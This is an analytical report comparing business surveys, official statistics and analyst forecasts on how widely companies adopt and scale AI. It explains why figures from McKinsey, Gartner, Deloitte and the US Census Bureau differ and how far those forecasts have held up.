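| Scaling or beyond | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Piloting | 18% | 17% | 14% | 18% |
| Experimenting | 25% | 16% | 23% | 19% |
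| No use | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

Among large companies, the share experimenting with AI fell and the share scaling it rose, while the share piloting it barely changed. Among smaller companies, experimenting fell and piloting rose, but scaling barely changed. Smaller companies come closest to the common picture of being stuck in pilots, but one year is too short to tell whether they are stuck or just moving later than large companies.

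Part of the gap may come from how McKinsey counts. An organisation is in the top row if it is scaling agents in *one or more* functions, and large companies have more functions. Suppose every function had a 5% chance of scaling agents, independently of the others. A company with ten functions would have a 40% chance of scaling agents in at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a company with five would have a 23% chance. Those chances nearly match the 2026 figures, even though each function is equally likely to be scaling agents in either company. This can't explain the growth, because large companies already had more functions in 2025.

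This also explains how reports that agents are widespread in large companies and reports that they are rare in any given department can both be right. Stanford HAI reported that deployment of agents was below 10% in nearly all business functions. McKinsey's 2026 results by function are similar, with about 12% of respondents scaling agents in the leading one.

### Why other surveys give lower figures

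Other recent surveys seem to show much less deployment. Gartner (2026) found that 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. In Deloitte's survey, 25% of respondents said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. A separate Gartner (2026) survey of managers who run companies' computing infrastructure and operations found that 28% of their AI use cases fully succeeded.

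| Survey | Question | Respondents | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Which phase has the organisation reached? | 1,719 people at all levels; this question only for those whose organisation uses AI | May–June 2026 | 44% scaling or beyond |
| Gartner, organisations | Has it scaled AI across business units or gone AI-first? | 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million | January–April 2026 | 22% |
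| Deloitte | What percentage of its AI experiments are in production? | 3,235 leaders, director level and above, involved in their company's AI work | August–September 2025 | 25% of respondents put it at 40% or more |
| Gartner, use cases | How did AI use cases turn out? | 782 infrastructure and operations leaders | November–December 2025 | 28% fully succeed, 20% fail |

The question column paraphrases the surveys, and Gartner's announcements don't give the exact wording. Even so, much of the difference comes from what each survey counts.

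McKinsey's top category, "at least scaling", sets a fairly low bar because it includes companies that have only started to extend AI as well as those that have finished. Some respondents may count giving everyone a chatbot as scaling AI, but others evidently don't, since 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the enterprise and only 44% placed its use of AI as a whole in the scaling phase. Only about two in ten respondents to the same survey said their organisation had reached the scaling phase with agents.

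To count towards Gartner's 22%, an organisation needed success in several business units or, more vaguely, an AI-first approach. The bases also differ, because McKinsey's 44% excludes organisations that don't use AI. Including them would lower it to about 39%. Company size can't explain the rest of the gap. Gartner excluded organisations with revenue below $50 million and McKinsey didn't, so with the same definition Gartner's sample should have produced the higher figure.

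Deloitte's finding that 25% of companies had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production is the easiest result to misread, because it contains two percentages. In September 2026, The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) presented the share of companies as a share of pilots, although Deloitte's press release had stated the result correctly. The average share of pilots that reach production could be anywhere from 10% to almost 55%. It would be 10% if the 25% of companies had deployed exactly 40% of their pilots and the rest had deployed none, and almost 55% if they had deployed all of their pilots and the rest just under 40%.

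A threshold based on the proportion of pilots deployed also favours companies that run few pilots. A company that deployed two of its five pilots reaches 40%, while one that deployed 39 of 100 falls short despite having nearly twenty times as many systems in production.

Deloitte surveyed only organisations that already had at least one AI system in daily use, so if "production" simply meant having one in use, the result would have been 100%. According to VentureBeat, 79% of respondents to Deloitte's 2022 survey said they had deployed three or more types of AI application at full scale, up from 62% the year before. The newer figure of 25% is based on a different definition, so it doesn't show that deployment has fallen since then.

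Gartner's survey of infrastructure leaders counted individual uses of AI, such as sorting requests to an IT help desk, rather than companies. Of these use cases, 28% fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, 20% failed outright, and about half fell somewhere in between. These figures describe past results, unlike Gartner's better-known forecasts of how many projects companies will abandon. Among the leaders themselves, 77% had at least one success and 57% had at least one failure. This is consistent with the results for use cases. If each leader had four use cases, each with an independent 28% chance of success and 20% chance of failure, 73% of leaders would have at least one success and 59% would have at least one failure. It is therefore accurate to say both that about three quarters of leaders have had at least one success with AI and that about three quarters of use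 cases have fallen short of full success.

The same company could count as scaling AI in one survey but not in another. For example, a hypothetical insurer has given every employee a chatbot and tried 20 other AI systems. Six are in regular use, all in the claims department, and two have produced the returns the company hoped for. A manager there could reasonably tell McKinsey that the company is scaling AI. It would probably not count among Gartner's 22%, because only one department has gone beyond the chatbot. With 30% of its experiments in production, it would also miss Deloitte's 40% mark. Its success rate would be 10% of the systems it tried, or 33% of those in regular use.

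### Deployment, use and profit

Workers don't always use the AI tools their companies deploy. Deloitte reports that the share of workers with approved access to AI tools grew from under 40% to just under 60% in a year. Fewer than 60% of those with access used the tools in their daily work, about the same as the year before. Together, these figures imply that at most about 36% of workers used approved tools daily, in companies that Deloitte selected because they already had AI in operation. Daily use still grew considerably because more workers had access, but it remains much less common than access.

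AI's reported effect on profit has changed even less. In 2026, 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes, or EBIT) to AI. That was about the same as in 2025, although the share of organisations scaling AI had grown by six percentage points. Only 6% both attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and described its value as significant, also unchanged from 2025. Yet 80% of respondents who used AI in their own jobs said it had made them more productive.

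The productivity figure may be inflated, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR found in an experiment with software developers. It also includes anyone who noticed any improvement. But even a real gain can leave profit unchanged. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million, including $30 million in wages. If AI saves 5% of its employees' time and the company cuts its wage bill to match, costs fall by $1.5 million and EBIT rises from $10 million to $11.5 million, before the cost of the AI. AI would then account for 13% of EBIT, well above the 5% in McKinsey's definition. If employees instead use the time to improve their presentations or leave work earlier, EBIT doesn't rise, and the company still has to pay for the software.

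Most companies seem to be closer to the second case. Only 14% of respondents said AI had contributed to a smaller workforce, so few companies can have used the time saved to cut staff and lower their wage costs. They could also use the time to sell more. Respondents most often reported extra revenue from AI in marketing and sales, where 37% of those whose organisation used it saw an increase, though usually of 5% or less.

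Savings within a single department can also be hard to see in a company's total costs. In supply chain management, 41% of respondents whose organisation used AI there reported lower costs, the highest share for any function. Most of them put the reduction at 10% or less. If a department accounts for a twentieth of the company's costs, a 10% saving there reduces the total by half a percent.

The cost of running AI offsets part of the gain. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs, including charges for *tokens*, the small units of text that AI models process. Michael Chui, one of the report's authors, says the price of a token has fallen but the number that companies use has risen faster. Still, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the following year.

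Returns may take time. Deloitte surveyed 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East in 2025 for *AI ROI*. Most said that a typical AI use case took two to four years to produce a satisfactory return, whereas companies usually expect technology investments to pay back within seven to 12 months. Only 6% reported payback in under a year. On that schedule, a company that began scaling AI after McKinsey's 2025 survey could expect a satisfactory return in 2027 at the earliest. If delay is the main reason for the flat result, the 37% should start to rise over the next few surveys, and delay will be a weak explanation if it hasn't risen by 2029.

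Some companies don't know whether AI pays. In Gartner's survey of 1,303 people, about 11% of organisations did not know what the respondent's function had spent on AI in 2025, yet 85% of the leaders planned to spend more in 2026. Gartner also found that "high performers" reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. But it defines high performers partly by their habit of cutting or dropping projects that do badly, so the figure is weaker evidence of good management than it looks. Suppose a company starts ten projects, five pay off, and it drops four of the failures. If it counts only the six it kept, its success rate is 83%, even if it chose projects no better than other companies did.

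In the same survey, the three uses of AI in IT that leaders pursued most often were detecting security threats (54%), automating the IT service desk (54%) and writing or reworking code (44%). Only writing or reworking code was also among the three uses with the most reports of positive returns. Gartner concludes that companies are following fashion when they should look for less common uses. Yet in its survey of infrastructure leaders, 53% said their successes came in IT service management, which includes the service desk. Both results could be true, because a popular use can produce many successes even if a modest proportion of attempts succeed. Neither result gives the success rate per attempt, which companies need when choosing their next project.

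Deloitte's next edition, based on a survey of 3,500 senior leaders, points to some improvement. In *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026), which announced the results on 29 October, 81% of the companies surveyed reported faster decisions and execution. According to *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, Deloitte's summary of the same survey, 28% now report revenue gains from AI, up from 20% in the January report. This needn't conflict with McKinsey's flat figure for profit, because higher revenue doesn't raise profit if costs rise by the same amount.

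Other comparisons between the two editions are less reliable. The new summary puts the share of companies "deeply transforming" their business at 25%. In January, 34% said they were starting to use AI for deep transformation, while 25% of leaders said AI was having a transformative effect on their company. The share has either fallen by nine points or not changed, depending on which January question matches the new figure. Job redesign is also hard to compare. The January report says that 84% of companies had *not* redesigned jobs around AI. The October summary says that 60% have done so to at least a moderate degree, but only 15% described the redesign as extensive or complete. If the January report counted only extensive redesign, the comparable share went from 16% to 15%.

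Deloitte's Australian page has a similar weakness. It reports that, since January, the share of Australian companies seeing efficiency gains has risen from 66% to 75%, and the share seeing revenue gains from 20% to 27%. But 66% and 20% were also the worldwide results in January, when only 100 of the 3,235 respondents were Australian. Unless the Australian results matched the worldwide ones, part of the apparent rise is the difference between Australia and everywhere else.

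### What executives expected of their own companies

Managers should find it easier to forecast what their own company will do than how fast AI will advance, since they help decide what the company does. McKinsey's surveys can be used to test such forecasts. In 2025, McKinsey asked respondents how they expected AI to change the size of their workforce over the next year, and in 2026 it asked how AI had changed it.

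| Effect of AI on the workforce | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

Respondents expected AI to change the size of their workforce more often than it did. In 2025, 45% expected AI to make their workforce grow or shrink, but only 22% reported a year later that it had. They overestimated job cuts by more than a factor of two, and they also overestimated growth.

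Several objections to the comparison are weak. McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, although most of the 2026 respondents hadn't answered in 2025. Even if AI had reduced the workforce at the organisation of every respondent who didn't know what had happened, the total would have been 27%, still below the 32% who had expected it. The second survey came ten or eleven months after the first, so it missed any cuts in the last weeks of the year, but these are unlikely to have been as numerous as those in all the months before.

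A better objection is that managers who expect a cut aren't certain of it. If each of the 32% had thought a cut 60% likely, we would expect about 19% of companies to make one, plus a few whose managers hadn't predicted it. That accounts for only part of the error. Managers may also misjudge AI's role. They may blame AI for a cut that falling sales would have caused anyway, or not notice that AI is why nobody replaced a colleague who left.

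The share of organisations expecting a decrease over the following year still rose, from 32% to 39%. If these expectations prove right as often as the earlier ones, about 17% of organisations will report a decrease in 2027. In Deloitte's survey of August and September 2025, 36% of companies expected to fully automate at least a tenth of their jobs within a year. McKinsey's results from the following spring suggest that this was optimistic, although a company can automate a job and move the person who did it to other work.

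Forecasting panels mostly underestimated how well AI systems would soon perform on benchmarks, while managers overestimated how quickly their companies would change in response. McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan suggests this is because an organisation's ability to absorb change, rather than the technology, increasingly limits adoption. Better models can make managers' plans more ambitious without shortening security reviews.

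Deloitte's forecast about pilots was even bolder. Only 25% of respondents had reached the 40% mark, but 54% expected to reach it within three to six months. Deloitte wrote that this showed "the pathway to value is clear and achievable", but an expectation shows only that respondents were confident. They answered in August and September 2025, so the period ended in March 2026 at the latest. On 20 April, Ammanath and Rowan (2026), who co-wrote the report, still wrote in *Fortune* that 54% of organisations "expect" to reach the mark. Deloitte's October summary has no new figure for it.

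Without one, the forecast can only be judged indirectly, and the signs are poor. It required a rise of 29 percentage points in half a year, while McKinsey's scaling share rose by six points in almost a year. Gartner's 22%, from the first four months of 2026, doesn't suggest a surge either. However, these surveys measure different things, and Deloitte's threshold makes large jumps possible. A company with three of its ten experiments in production needs to deploy only one more to reach 40%. If many companies were just below that threshold in September 2025, the share above it could have doubled by spring with very little additional AI in regular use.

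## Why do official statistics show less AI use than company surveys?

Official statistics cover the small firms that make up most of any economy, while company surveys overrepresent large firms, which use AI more. But this explains only part of the gap. Two American surveys from the same months differ by more than a factor of two even after adjustment for firm size, apparently because people disagree about what counts as using AI or don't know whether their colleagues use it.

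In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, 89% of respondents reported regular use of AI at their organisation. Official figures are far lower. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives a rate of 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from about 20% while McKinsey's survey was running. Eurostat, which leaves out businesses with fewer than ten workers, put the share of European Union businesses using AI at 20% in 2025.

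*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, falls between the official statistics and the company surveys. It found that 69% of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia used AI. The executives came from panels run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University. The American and British panels recruit by telephone, confirm each person's position and do not pay participants. The Bundesbank draws its sample from the German business register. These executives regularly answer questions about topics such as sales and employment, so an interest in AI is unlikely to be why they take part, which makes the 69% harder to dismiss than McKinsey's 89%.

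| Survey | What respondents were asked | Dates | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Does the organisation regularly use AI in at least one function? | May–June 2026 | 89% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Which of seven kinds of AI technology does the firm currently use? | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
| US Census Bureau | Did the business use AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks? | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

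### How much does firm size explain?

The share of firms that use AI can be very different from the share of employees who work in those firms. Suppose an economy has 980 firms with five employees each, 15% of which use AI, and 20 firms with 2,000 employees each, 70% of which use it. Then 147 small firms and 14 large ones use AI, or about 16% of all firms. But the small firms employ only 4,900 people and the large ones employ 40,000, so about 64% of employees work in a firm that uses AI. Now suppose a survey of this economy got 36% of its answers from large firms, the proportion of McKinsey's respondents whose organisations have over $1 billion in revenue. It would report a rate of 35%, well above the share of firms that use AI and well below the share of employees who work in them.

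In the real American economy, too, most firms are small but most jobs are at large firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees but account for 27% of jobs. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and account for 56% of jobs. The Census sample roughly follows the distribution of firms, whereas 27% of the responses to the Atlanta Fed's questions on AI came from firms with at least 250 employees.

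Large firms are also more likely to use AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it in spring 2026, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer.

In late 2025, the Census rate of AI use in the United States was about 18%, while the Atlanta Fed's was 78%. Yotzov and colleagues describe the 78% as a share of firms, but Allen explains that the Atlanta Fed weights its figure by employment, so it approximates the share of the workforce at firms that use AI. Weighting explains only part of the gap, since the unweighted share of firms in the Atlanta Fed's sample was 69.4%.

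Allen considers the difference in samples and units of analysis the most important reason for the gap, but later Census results suggest that it is not the main one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI, based on answers from about 117,000 businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. Weighting by employment raises the figure to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys and leaves 46 unexplained.

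Firm size can't fully explain McKinsey's figure either. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the industries that use AI most, the Census rates were between 50% and 60%. McKinsey's survey took place a few months later and covered 97 countries, but the US rate rose by only about three points in the meantime.

McKinsey weights its responses by each country's share of world output, which gives rich countries more weight than poor ones with the same number of firms. This may raise its figure a little, because Stanford HAI reports that the use of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, is strongly correlated with income per person. McKinsey also reports percentages of respondents rather than companies, so a company with several respondents could count more than once.

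The Census survey's response rate is only about 10%, but non-response alone couldn't produce a gap this large. If 20% of the businesses that replied used AI, 97% of those that didn't reply would have to use it for the true rate to reach 89%.

### What do people count as use?

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives to tick the technologies their firm used from a list that included text generation with large language models, visual content creation, machine learning for data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. The Census Bureau asked a single question about AI, with examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. A manager whose marketing team makes pictures with AI might overlook this when answering the Census question, but remember it if they saw "visual content creation" on a list.

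The list also covers technologies that some people wouldn't call AI, such as ordinary factory robots, but these can't account for most of the difference. Allen reports an employment-weighted rate of about 54% for large language models alone, which is still far above the Census Bureau's 32% for all AI.

Many of the executives' firms may use AI very lightly. Among the executives, 72% used AI in a typical working week, but 41% used it for no more than an hour, and the average was 1.5 hours. Executives may disagree about whether a finance director asking a chatbot to tidy up a few emails counts as the firm using AI. More executives used AI personally than said their firm used it, so at least some didn't count their own use.

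The Census Bureau originally wanted to capture only significant AI use. It has since changed the wording, but Allen suggests that respondents may still be thinking only of significant use when they answer. Each business receives the survey four or five times over a year before a new sample replaces the old one. If Allen is right, part of the 2026 rise in reported use could come from newer respondents who never saw the original question.

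The Census Bureau's two-week window probably matters much less. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a household survey that Allen compares with the two business surveys, 40.7% of American workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their job, and 35.2% had used it in the previous week. Even a one-week window therefore misses only about a seventh of these users. It should miss a smaller share of firms, because a firm counts if anyone there has used AI.

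Counting staff's own use of AI makes a larger difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment. These figures are five and nine points higher than the figures for use in a business function. They can't be added to the official rate, because they may cover mostly the same firms, but they show that some businesses answer "no" while their staff use AI.

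Even the 41% is probably too low. It is the share of employees in businesses where somebody uses AI for work, and it matches the share of workers who say they use generative AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone in those businesses used it and almost nobody elsewhere did. The household survey also covers people the Census survey leaves out, such as public employees, but a likelier explanation for the discrepancy is that the person who answers for a business often doesn't know whether colleagues use AI.

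Allen doubts that staff using AI without their managers' knowledge is still a major reason for the differences between surveys, since executives already report such high rates. That is good reason to think executives know about this use, but the person who completes the Census form may not be an executive. In late 2025, about 10–11% of respondents chose "do not know" on the Census question. Excluding them would raise the reported rate of AI use from 18% to about 20%, and even if all their businesses used AI, the rate would be only about 29%.

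Executives may also exaggerate their firm's AI use. Allen points out that they can face pressure to present AI as a way of making their company more efficient, but nobody has measured how much this affects their answers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives have the best view of their own firm. Both could be true, because an executive can know that AI is only in a small trial and still be too quick to say the firm uses it.

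### How new wording changed the US figures

When the Census Bureau first asked businesses about AI in September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so a restaurant that wrote its advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. The rate had reached about 10% by late 2025. When the Bureau changed the wording that November to AI used "in any of its business functions", the measured rate jumped to about 18%, a larger increase than in the previous two years.

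The effect was proportionally larger in some industries than in others. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. That makes sense because a manufacturer's accounts department doesn't produce its goods, whereas a consultant's written report is the service the client pays for. A chart that joins the old and new series would therefore show a rise in AI use that didn't happen, with the largest proportional rise in industries that use AI mainly in the office.

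Small movements in the series can also mislead. In September 2025, a chart from the investment firm Apollo Global Management appeared to show AI use falling among large companies, from about 14% to 12% of firms with at least 250 employees over the summer. Willison (2026) repeated the analysis a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new wording, the rate for these firms rose from about 30% early in 2026 to 40.7% in October. The change of question makes it impossible to say how deep the dip was, but AI use among large firms clearly didn't keep falling.

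The wording changed again in October 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed on 29 September, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". From 19 October, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. It also replaced examples of technologies, such as machine learning, with everyday uses, such as marketing, coding, customer service and pricing.

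According to Kent Applied, the national rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the wording changed, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. If the summer's growth had continued, those two figures would have been about 25.1% and 25.6%. Shortfalls of less than a percentage point are within the survey's usual fluctuations, since the rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks early in 2026 with no change of wording. The new wording could also have two effects that cancel out, because the unfamiliar name may lead some people to answer no while the more practical examples may remind others of something they do use.

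### McKinsey's definition has changed too

McKinsey's long-running chart of AI use also combines several definitions. In 2017, McKinsey counted an organisation as an AI user if it used AI in a core part of its business or at scale. McKinsey's notes list three later definitions.

| Surveys | What counted as using AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | At least one AI capability embedded in business processes or products | 47%, 58% |
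| 2020–24 | AI adopted in at least one function | 50%, 56%, 50%, 55%, then 72% and 78% in two surveys in 2024 |
| 2025–26 | Regular use of AI in at least one function | 88%, 89% |

The fall from 58% to 50% in 2020 coincided with a new definition, so it isn't good evidence that organisations gave up AI. The definition also changed when the figure rose from 78% to 88% in 2025, and it isn't obvious whether the new wording raised or lowered the figure. "Regular use" is a stricter test for companies that bought an AI system and rarely use it, but a looser one for companies whose staff use chatbots every day although management never formally adopted them.

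The largest jump in McKinsey's surveys, from 55% in 2023 to 72% in early 2024, happened while the definition of AI adoption stayed the same. It came soon after ChatGPT and similar products had made AI available to anyone with a web browser, so an organisation could count as having adopted AI with far less effort than in 2020. The surveys are therefore good evidence that AI use rose substantially after 2023, but not that it nearly doubled between 2018 and 2026.

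Stanford HAI's figure of 88% for 2025 appears to be McKinsey's, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence of wide adoption.

### Level, trend and depth

Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of American businesses that use AI, and prefers the household survey for the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs. He treats the Atlanta Fed's 78% as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work. McKinsey's 89% is less useful for estimating the level of AI use because its respondents don't represent any clearly defined population of firms.

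Payment records don't depend on how a survey question is worded, but they measure spending rather than use. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses tracked by Ramp, a platform companies use to manage spending, paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Ramp's data exclude free tools and anything its customers buy elsewhere, and they can include companies that pay for subscriptions nobody uses.

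The Census series is also the better guide to the recent trend, as long as the survey's wording stays the same. It rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. McKinsey's figure gained one point between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, but at 89% it has little room to rise. The Bank of England's panel shows strong growth as well, from 61% of British firms in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year.

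Businesses also forecast their AI use in the Census survey, and their forecasts have been fairly accurate. Around the end of 2025, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and 21.7% were using it in late June. McKinsey's respondents did much worse at predicting job cuts, but it is harder to predict what AI will change than whether a business will use it at all.

McKinsey has an advantage in measuring depth of use because it asks which phase an organisation has reached and how many functions use AI. In 2026, 56% of its respondents reported use in three or more functions, or about 63% of those whose organisations used AI. In the Census survey, 57% of businesses that used AI did so in three or fewer functions, so 43% used it in four or more. McKinsey's 63% includes organisations with exactly three functions and the Census Bureau's 43% does not, so the surveys may differ much less on how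 widely users apply AI than on how many users there are.

They also largely agree that AI has had little effect on employment so far. More than 90% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on their firm's headcount over the previous three years. In the Census results that Tabarrok cites, 95.7% reported no change over the previous six months.

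## What do analysts' forecasts and project failure rates rest on?

Analysts' forecasts and project failure rates rest mainly on analysts' judgement, conversations with clients, and surveys that define failure in very different ways. Gartner's forecast that companies would abandon at least 30% of their generative AI projects appears to have come true, but it was modest, because Gartner had earlier found that nearly half of AI models never got from pilot to production. The most quoted failure rate, 95%, comes from a small study in which projects had about six months to show results.

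### How an analyst firm makes a forecast

Gartner has more than 2,000 experts who advise over 15,000 organisations, according to its *Research & Advisory Overview*. An analyst who covers AI agents learns about the market from clients who ask which product to buy or why a project has stalled, from suppliers who present their products in vendor briefings, and from Gartner's surveys. Suppliers do not have to be clients to request a briefing. The analyst turns the information from these sources into a position, which other Gartner analysts review and managers check before publication. Suppliers sometimes get between four hours and a week to check the facts about their own products, according to Gartner's *Ombuds FAQs*. For the press, the position often becomes a single sentence with a percentage and a date.

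Turning client conversations into a percentage is the hard step. Suppose 50 clients each describe one AI agent project to an analyst, and 25 of them have cancelled it. Clients in trouble have more reason to call, so the analyst may sensibly forecast a cancellation rate of 40% instead of 50%. A colleague might choose 30%. Peer reviewers should catch an unreasonable adjustment, but they can't tell which of these two forecasts is right, because they work for the same firm and hear from the same sort of client.

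A former Gartner employee writes in APMdigest's *What to Look for in an Analyst Report* that the firm's analysts can publish any opinion they can defend, as long as they follow its research process. The instructions for a branded document such as the Magic Quadrant, which compares the suppliers in a market, are over 30 pages long. Gartner publishes only a small part of them and shows clients more.

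Analyst firms usually give the public a press release and reserve the full report for clients. Outsiders can therefore check a forecast's wording and date, and what any survey in the release measured, but not how the analyst arrived at the number.

Gartner's rules on quotation also make old forecasts less visible. Anyone who wants to quote its research needs permission, and the passage must be less than 12 months old unless Gartner has marked it "Foundational". This stops companies from advertising with outdated advice. But Gartner's 2024 forecast about abandoned projects covered 17 months, and its 2025 forecast about AI agents covers 30, so both exceed the age limit before anyone can know whether they were right.

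### The Hype Cycle

Gartner's best-known product of this kind is the Hype Cycle, a curve it has published every year since 1995. The curve plots how much people expect of a technology over time. Expectations rise quickly after an early breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations". They fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when products disappoint, then climb gradually to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary use. In each edition, Gartner places a few dozen technologies on the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau.

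Gartner describes the research behind its Hype Cycles and other products as a mix of "analyst-led, practitioner-sourced and data-driven" work. The public abstract of its *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* lists what buyers get for each technology, including a definition, drivers, obstacles and sample vendors. Gartner publishes no formula for turning evidence into a position on the curve. Two analysts who agree on the facts about AI agents could still place them at different points because one expects enthusiasm to rise further.

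The charts are public, though, and each position on them implies a forecast. A technology at the peak this year should later be in the trough and eventually on the plateau, so anyone can check old charts against what happened. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, did so for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved along the curve roughly as expected. About 50 appeared in a single edition and never again. Icon Ventures says the predictions held up "not that well." *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary on the ipSpace networking blog, picks out two of his other lessons, that people overlooked major technologies even as these were becoming mainstream and that many other technologies died.

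*The Economist* built on Mullany's data in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. If so, predicting a recovery for every technology in the trough would be wrong more often than right.

But a technology can disappear from the chart without having failed. Gartner may drop it because it has become too ordinary to call emerging, or because a newer name has replaced the old one. Anyone tracking the technologies has to judge these cases, and Mullany's judgements affect both results because *The Economist* started from his data.

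### A forecast that was hard to get wrong

In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025 because of poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, rising costs or unclear business value. The announcement contained no data on how many projects companies had abandoned. It mentioned a survey of 822 business leaders from late 2023, but the results it gave were about benefits. Respondents reported, on average, 15.8% more revenue, 15.2% lower costs and 22.6% higher productivity.

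Gartner has since reported, in *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, that at least 50% of generative AI projects were abandoned after proof of concept "by the end of last year", which appears to mean 2025. Gartner says it analysed "hundreds" of projects to find the main causes of failure, but doesn't explain how it calculated the 50% or what it counted as abandoned. It also repeats the four reasons from the forecast almost word for word, whereas a count of real projects would normally show that some reasons were common and others rare.

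Gartner said in a January 2026 webinar, *The Top 10 Reasons Why GenAI Projects Fail*, that more than half of generative AI projects "stall" before production. That is a weaker claim than saying they failed, because a stalled project can start again.

Gartner's 30% forecast has some support from outside the firm. *The GenAI abandonment landscape*, a page by the hotel and tourism consultancy Horwath HTL, calls the figure a low estimate. It cites a 2025 S&P Global survey in which the average company scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept before production. So the forecast was probably correct.

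Although Gartner's forecast set a threshold of "at least 30%", nobody outside Gartner could have proved it wrong, because the announcement didn't define "abandoned" or specify which projects counted. Suppose companies start 100 projects, complete a proof of concept for 60 and then drop 24 of those. The abandonment rate is 24% if all projects count, which makes the forecast wrong, or 40% if only those that completed a proof of concept count, which makes it right. It is also unclear whether a company has abandoned a project if it replaces its own chatbot with one it has bought, or how to count a project that began in December 2025 and had no time to fail.

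The 30% threshold was also low. AI, Data and Analytics Network's *New Gartner Study Places AI's biggest problem on production, not talent acquisition* reports an earlier Gartner finding that 54% of AI models moved from pilot to production, which means 46% did not. A proof of concept comes before a pilot, so the share that fails to get from proof of concept to production should be at least 46%. Anyone who expected generative AI to do about as well as earlier AI would have predicted a figure well above 30%.

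Gartner's "at least 30%" forecast would also be correct whether the true share of failed projects was 31% or 90%. If it was 50%, Gartner was right, but a company that had planned to lose 30% of its projects was badly prepared. The LEAP panel avoids this problem by giving low, central and high forecasts.

### The forecast for AI agents

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The announcement also included a poll about investment in AI agents, which can't be used to calculate a cancellation rate. Of the 3,412 people polled at a Gartner webinar in January 2025, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, while 31% were waiting or unsure.

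The deadline is still a year away, and no public count of cancelled agent projects exists. In August 2026, almost halfway through the forecast period, an analyst at Gartner Japan repeated the 40% figure and the three reasons, according to the Japanese trade publication DIGITAL X (2026). An interim figure would have been more useful, because a cancellation rate of 5% by then would make the forecast look doubtful and a rate of 35% would make it look cautious.

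The forecast figure hasn't changed, but the argument for it partly has. In 2025, Gartner's Anushree Verma said that models lacked the maturity and independence to achieve complex business goals. In 2026, the Japanese analyst stressed that agents' abilities were developing faster than the means of controlling them. He also warned that suppliers were moving from fixed fees to charges based on use, which can produce unexpected bills. Better models weaken Verma's argument but may strengthen the Japanese analyst's, because companies will give more capable agents more to do. Both arguments could support a figure of about 40%, but that would be something of a coincidence.

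This forecast has the further problem that it's unclear what counts as an AI agent project. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell AI agents actually did, and that many of the others had relabelled chatbots and older automation tools. If a company bought a relabelled chatbot in 2025 and cancels it in 2027, the cancellation counts only if the chatbot counted as an agent project. Excluding such purchases could change the result a great deal, and Gartner hasn't said whether it will exclude them.

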